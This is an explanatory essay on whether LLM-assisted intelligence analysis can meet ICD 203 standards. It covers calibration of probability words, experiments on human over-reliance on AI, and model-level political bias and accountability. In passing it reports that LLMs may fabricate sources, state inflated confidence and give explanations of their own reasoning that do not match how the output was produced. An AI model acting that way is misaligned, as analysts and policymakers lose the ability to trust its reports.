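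In *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question published by Air University, the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing ask how to verify that LLMs comply with ICD 203 on objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources. The page does not answer the question. The staff call the ability to summarise everything the IC knows about a topic "too powerful a tool to ignore", but warn that identical inputs can give different outputs and that an LLM may fabricate its sources. Because outputs can vary, a tester would have to run each prompt many times and report how often the output complied.

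### Why a model's probabilities are not likelihoods

When an LLM writes, it calculates the probabilities of words, not of events. CTC Sentinel (2025), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, explains that an LLM's output is probabilistic and depends on the words in the prompt. Suppose a model has written "Norland's navy is" and assigns 60% to "likely" as the next word, 15% to "probably" and 10% to "unlikely". The 60% is the probability of the word "likely" coming next, not the chance that the navy will lay mines. "Probably" has a separate 15%, even though ICD 203 gives the two words the same meaning. Rewording the question could change all three numbers even if the situation in Norland stayed the same.

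The 60% is not a confidence level either, because it does not measure how good the evidence is. A model might assign 99% probability to the word "likely" because one planted report repeats it. An analyst who spotted the deception would have low confidence in the same judgment.

Word probabilities can still be useful. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites a review which found that the confidence implied by these probabilities is more reliable than the confidence a model states in words, which tends to be too high. In another study it cites, models' stated confidence was close to the maximum whether the answer was right or wrong. These findings do not come from intelligence forecasts, but they are a good reason to distrust "we have high confidence" in a machine's draft until an analyst has checked the sources behind it.

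### How models use probability words

Petridis and colleagues also tested what probability words mean to LLMs. They asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions, ten times per expression, and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models as a group ranked the expressions in the same order as people but generally gave higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. ICD 203's scale omits "possible", but it includes seven of the other expressions, such as "unlikely" and "almost certain".

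In a second experiment, each model received a number, chose a word for it and then, in a separate query, turned the word back into a number. On average, GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Four smaller models were off by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Near the edge of a band, even a 5-point error can change the term used, for example by moving a 78% chance from "likely" to "very likely".

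Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent but did not remove the upward shift. It also caused errors in some small models, such as GPT-5.4 nano, which once gave an explanation that ended in a 90% chance for "impossible".

The prompts did not include ICD 203's table, so these results concern ordinary usage of probability terms. An agency could have the model produce a numerical probability and use simple software to look up the matching term in the table. This would standardize the wording but would not correct a bad estimate.

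LLMs may have more trouble reading probability words than writing them. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work in which models assigned a higher probability to the same word when it accompanied a statement they treated as true. The effect was much larger than in people. If this also happens with intelligence reports, an LLM could distort a source's "unlikely" in a summary because the claim conflicts with its training data. Keeping the source's exact words would avoid that.

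*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 interpreted some words expressing uncertainty as people do, but not others. Those models are long out of date, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

### What forty judgments can prove

A model that always uses "likely" to mean 70% can still be wrong about which events are likely. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, has to be tested against outcomes. Suppose an agency marks 40 judgments "likely", which ICD 203 defines as 55–80%. Between 22 and 32 of them should come true. If only 18 do (45%), the agency appears to have overstated the probabilities.

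But 40 judgments are too few to prove it. The standard error, which measures how much the rate would vary by chance, is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 40), or about 8 percentage points. A rough 95% range runs from 30% to 60%, which includes 55%, the bottom of the band. If every event had a 55% chance, 18 or fewer would come true about 13% of the time.

The agency is hard to fault because "likely" covers a wide band of probabilities. If the analysts had written "67%" each time and that probability had been correct, the chance of 18 or fewer of the forty events happening would have been less than 1%. With "likely", it would take about 100 judgments at the same 45% rate for the result to fall two standard errors below the bottom of the band. These figures assume that the events are independent, but forty judgments about one crisis may fail together.

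An LLM can answer hundreds of forecasting questions in a day, so it could build a large enough sample much faster than a team of analysts. The outcomes must come after both its training data and the documents it receives, or the model may recall the answer. Petridis and colleagues asked about the meaning of words, not about events, so they did not run this kind of test. Even good results on public questions would only suggest how a model might perform with secret and possibly deceptive reporting.

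An agency could store the model's original probability alongside the analyst's final one and score both to test whether analysts improve the model's estimates or make them worse. The agency would have to restart the model's record with each new version.

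## Can AI-assisted analysis stay objective, and who answers for its judgments?

ICD 203 requires analysts to be objective, which is harder when some of the assumptions come from a machine. Suppose an analyst asks an LLM why Norland's navy is loading mines and gets three explanations, all based on the assumption that the president ordered it. The analyst could examine every personal bias and still never consider whether the navy was acting on its own.

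McMahon thinks a fair reading of the directive already covers this case, because an LLM's draft is one more influence to watch, like an agency's existing position. But an analyst can read an earlier assessment, check its date and ask whoever wrote it what they meant. An LLM may influence the analyst before they have formed a view, through the choice of documents or the framing of the question. If the tool draws on finished assessments, it may also repeat the agency's existing position as if it were a new finding.

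### How AI could change an analyst's judgment

In a research note in the June 2026 issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, the journal of the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, an associate professor at the National Intelligence University develops this worry into a broader argument. It starts from the theory that thinking is spread across people, documents and tools. Earlier technology gave analysts more material but left the interpretation to them. Generative AI proposes hypotheses and builds narratives, so it takes part in the reasoning each time the analyst returns to it.

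The author predicts several kinds of harm but reports no measurements of them. AI text sounds authoritative, so analysts may give it too much weight and pass convincing but wrong explanations on to colleagues. Models may also pull analysts towards the most common interpretation, when the standards call for alternatives. Junior analysts who consult a model have fewer exchanges with mentors, which is how they learn to think through a problem. An analyst short of time may stop interpreting the evidence and only judge the machine's interpretation.

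The author makes five recommendations:

1. Separate AI contributions from human ones, and describe the prompts.
2. Reinforce or mandate dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis, so that human thinking stays at the centre.
3. Combine several models with human judgment, so that the tools do not all push towards one answer.
4. Train analysts to recognise invented facts, bias and overconfidence.
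5. Keep audit logs, validate outputs, and review failures to see whether AI contributed.

The fifth may be difficult to carry out. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms which reward speed and legibility gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that these pressures rarely show up as immediate error. An agency that opens the logs only after a visible failure could therefore leave them unopened for a long time.

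### Does the argument need AI to be unable to think?

The research note also states flatly that AI cannot think. It bases this partly on LLMs' descriptions of themselves as generating patterns and not new knowledge. This is poor evidence, because a model's description of itself comes from its training, like everything else it writes. AI systems have also proved previously unproved mathematical results, which are new knowledge by any ordinary definition.

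Most of the argument holds without the premise. Convergence, for example, depends on many people using the same model, and a very capable model could make it more dangerous. Suppose five agencies assess Norland separately, and each has a 30% chance of overlooking the right explanation. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five overlook it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Now suppose all five accept the answer of one model that overlooks it only 10% of the time. Each agency is more reliable, but the chance that they all fail together rises to 10%. Real agencies are never fully independent, as the Iraq estimate showed, so the actual increase would be smaller. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and models trained on much the same text may not.

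A better model doesn't remove the concern about junior analysts either, since it leaves them less work to practise on. It is less clear whether overweighting the model's output remains a concern. If a model is right more often than the analyst, deferring to it may improve accuracy on average, and the problem becomes knowing when not to defer.

The recommendation to keep human thinking at the centre depends most on the premise that AI cannot reason. If that is true, the analyst has to supply the reasoning or the product will be bad. But if AI reasons better than the analyst, human intervention may sometimes make the judgment worse, and has to be justified by accountability instead.

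### What experiments on reliance have found

McMahon cites two experiments that measured the danger of deferring to AI, though neither involved intelligence analysts. In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 management consultants, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as proposing and marketing a new product, those with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced markedly better results.

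The researchers also set a business problem designed to mislead the model. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. About 84% of consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60–70% of those with it. The consultants who had received a short training in using the model did worst, so an agency can't count on a brief course to solve the problem. The study also found that ideas produced with GPT-4 were better on average but more alike.

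In the other experiment, from 2022, Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to assess 44 job applications with the help of AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one because they put in less effort and deferred to the software.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well solve the business problem. The recruiters' result is harder to dismiss because it suggests that people check less as a tool improves. That result probably doesn't apply directly to intelligence, where colleagues and managers review a draft before it goes out, though they may be using the same tool.

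### What AI could do for objectivity

Analysts without AI are not especially objective either, because they get attached to old judgments and cannot read everything. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), written with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute after workshops in Washington and Canberra, argues that AI can remedy this. A typical product rests on a few strong pieces of evidence collected by hand, so the analyst can easily miss a report that contradicts them. An LLM can search far more material and point the analyst to that report.

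AI could also search drafts and long-standing judgments for logical fallacies, and suggest scenarios such as the ten most likely causes of unrest in a country. The workshop report notes that answers for this job need to be plausible more than explainable, because the analyst will investigate them anyway. AI could also help with structured analytic techniques, the formal exercises that the CIA and other agencies adopted more widely after the failures of the early 2000s. One of these is analysis of competing hypotheses, in which the analyst tests several explanations against the evidence to see which fits best. Analysts often skip these exercises because they take so long.

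SCSP suggests that LLMs could weigh information without the analyst's existing biases, but also warns that they may amplify biases in their training texts. Both can be true, because a model has no career stake in past judgments but may have biases that the analyst does not share. It is most useful as a check where its mistakes differ from the analyst's, and that advantage shrinks once it has written the first draft.

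An appendix to the same report compares the views of technologists and practitioners at the workshops. The technologists expected AI to produce more valuable assessments of more targets and to automate human quality checks. The practitioners, who had worked as analysts or alongside them, expected AI to help with ideas, hypothesis testing and simple, low-risk tasks. Neither group was disinterested, since some of the technologists worked for companies that sell to intelligence agencies and the practitioners had a profession to protect.

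The practitioners lent some support to the worry about junior analysts. They cautioned that filtering out all but the most relevant reports would weaken expertise, because analysts learn their subject partly by reading peripheral material. Managers' reviews also train staff, but one private-sector participant expected them to become less necessary. AI would therefore save some of its time by cutting work that develops analysts' judgment.

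Refusing AI also carries risks. In *The Incalculable Element*, Brown (2024) described a heated debate in the IC over how quickly and thoroughly to adopt it. Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, argues for urgency in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, which proposes six forms of "software-defined intelligence" and investments and policy changes to support them. The paper warns that without change the IC risks becoming obsolete before it realises it. An article on tradecraft reform in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that the IC already supplies a shrinking share of the information decision-makers receive. A minister or general who turns to a commercial chatbot because the official assessment is late will not have the protection of ICD 203.

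### When is a machine's alternative good enough?

Rival hypotheses are the most obvious contribution an LLM can make, since it can list ten in seconds. McMahon proposes conditions for counting a rival hypothesis towards the analysis of alternatives. The hypothesis must be plausible, and the tool must separate the information, assumptions and judgments behind it, as it would for the main judgment. The tool must also give its reasons for rating the hypothesis less persuasive, and identify whether the weakness lies in the evidence, the assumptions or the analysis.

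The statement "The loading may also be an exercise" would fail. To pass, the tool would have to cite the naval officer's report, state the assumption that the officer would have heard about a real operation, and explain that the alternative is weaker because the officer's knowledge is second-hand. To keep the criteria simple enough to test, McMahon leaves out two other elements that ICD 203 calls for: the implications for US interests and the indicators that would change the likelihood.

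The criteria also apply to each alternative separately, so ten explanations could all pass while sharing the assumption that the president controls the navy. A tester should look at what the whole set leaves out, and an analyst can help by writing down some hypotheses before opening the tool.

### How one model could tilt many reports

AI also creates a new threat to political independence, because one decision about a model could influence hundreds of products without anyone pressuring an analyst.

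According to SCSP, an LLM's output depends on its architecture, data, training methods and prompts, and even slight changes to any of them can have significant effects. The workshop report discusses these effects in terms of performance, but they could also be political. If a supplier trained its model to describe a friendly government gently, summaries and draft judgments about that government could be milder at every agency that used the model. An agency could introduce a similar bias by adding a standing instruction to follow its established position. The White House's June 2026 memorandum may add to the risk, because a supplier that could lose its contracts over conduct at odds with administration policy has a reason not to offend the administration. There is no public evidence that any of this has happened in US intelligence.

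Models from foreign suppliers raise a related concern. The Cipher Brief's *What Beijing Calls Open, Washington Should Call an Operation* (2026), by researchers at Vanderbilt University, predicts a Chinese influence operation that Beijing will not have to run because "the world will download it". US agencies are unlikely to put a Chinese model on a secret network, but they could still use one indirectly, for instance through a commercial product that summarises foreign news.

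The analytic ombuds would struggle to detect a slight bias, because complaints usually concern particular products and each product may look fine on its own. Testing the model is more promising. An agency could ask a question about two countries, then repeat it with their names swapped, or it could compare models from different suppliers. SCSP also says agencies should archive training data and settings for high-risk uses, so that testers can check for bias and repeat a result. A supplier may refuse to hand over its training data, but an agency can at least keep its own instructions and a record of each model version.

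*Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?* (Russo, 2026) responds to a December 2025 essay in the CIA's journal that imagines people and AI working together to understand and influence adversaries. Russo sees a political risk in giving a system this purpose, because it could blur the line between analysis and advocacy. The concern is reasonable, since a system built to make a policy succeed is badly placed to report that the policy is failing. However, the CIA journal essay is not agency policy.

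### Who answers for the judgment?

Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or watch its missile sites, so they delegate their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. On this account, an analyst who has an LLM read ten thousand cables is delegating again. The policymaker can still ask the analyst to explain a judgment, and stop trusting an analyst who cannot. A model cannot be held to account in this way, so a person has to remain answerable for what it does.

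McMahon would write this into ICD 203. The proposed text, from June 2024, would go in the section on objectivity. Analysts who use generative AI to inform a judgment would have to rely on "their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, their evidence and their confidence. They would also have to follow the IC's AI ethics framework and their agency's rules. Seven months later ODNI issued ICD 505, which covers some of the same ground:

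| | ICD 505 | McMahon's text |
|---|---|---|
| Who has most of the duties | The agency | The analyst |
| Control over the result | Staff must be able to challenge, reject or replace a tool's findings "when appropriate" | Analysts must use independent judgment and explain it |
| Notice to recipients | Required if AI produced or "substantially influenced" the data, with exceptions | None |
| Records | Traceable data, a registry and audits | None |
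| Free public chatbots | Mostly exempt | Covered |

The amendment would still add something, mainly a personal duty for analysts to explain their judgments, whichever tools they used. But "independent judgment" is hard to verify. When an analyst agrees with a machine's draft, a reviewer cannot tell whether the analyst thought it through or accepted it in haste. The CIA's plan to have AI "coworkers" help draft key judgments will make such cases common. Placing the amendment under objectivity is also a weakness, because ODNI's product reviews grade the nine tradecraft standards, and objectivity is not one of them.

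Better records would help. An article on "AI-native" analysis in The Cipher Brief points out that the alternatives and source biases an analyst weighed are usually lost once the finished document goes out, and argues that AI tools could preserve them in a searchable, auditable log. Such a log would show that the tool had generated an alternative, but not that the analyst had considered it. If the log also recorded the analyst's view before the tool produced its assessment, a reviewer could at least see whether that view had changed.

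McMahon also proposes a standing working group to study how AI affects the standards and advise the head of Mission Integration on changing them. ODNI's council of AI chiefs, which a Mission Integration official advises, could do part of this job, but it covers AI in general.

The other proposal is a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people work out in advance how a project might fail. One committee would write scenarios in which analysts use an AI tool during a crisis. Another would look for ways the tool could contribute to an intelligence failure, and the IC would turn the findings into guidelines. In a Norland scenario, the second committee might notice that the tool ranks naval reports by how often other reports cite them, so a correct warning from a new source appears on page nine.

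An analyst can explain reasoning that a model supplied only if the analyst can check it. Suppose the model produces an argument that the satellite images and the intercepted order together point to mining. The analyst can open both, test each step and defend the conclusion, just as if a colleague had suggested it. Asking the model for an explanation is no substitute for this check, because an LLM's account of its own reasoning may not correctly reflect how it produced its output. McMahon wants tools to meet a federal standard that requires explanations to do so.

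A tool might instead find that Norland's radio traffic resembles the traffic before earlier mining operations, in a pattern that no person can confirm. As SCSP describes it, the agency must then either act on something nobody can verify or ignore it and risk missing an attack. The workshop report suggests treating such a system like a human source, by tracking its record, spot-checking its output and seeking corroboration. The analyst could then tell the president how often the tool had been right, but not why the pattern points to mining.

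Neither approach covers what the tool left out. An analyst cannot explain why a report did not matter if the tool never showed it to them, so the officials who chose and tested the tool should have to answer for the omission.
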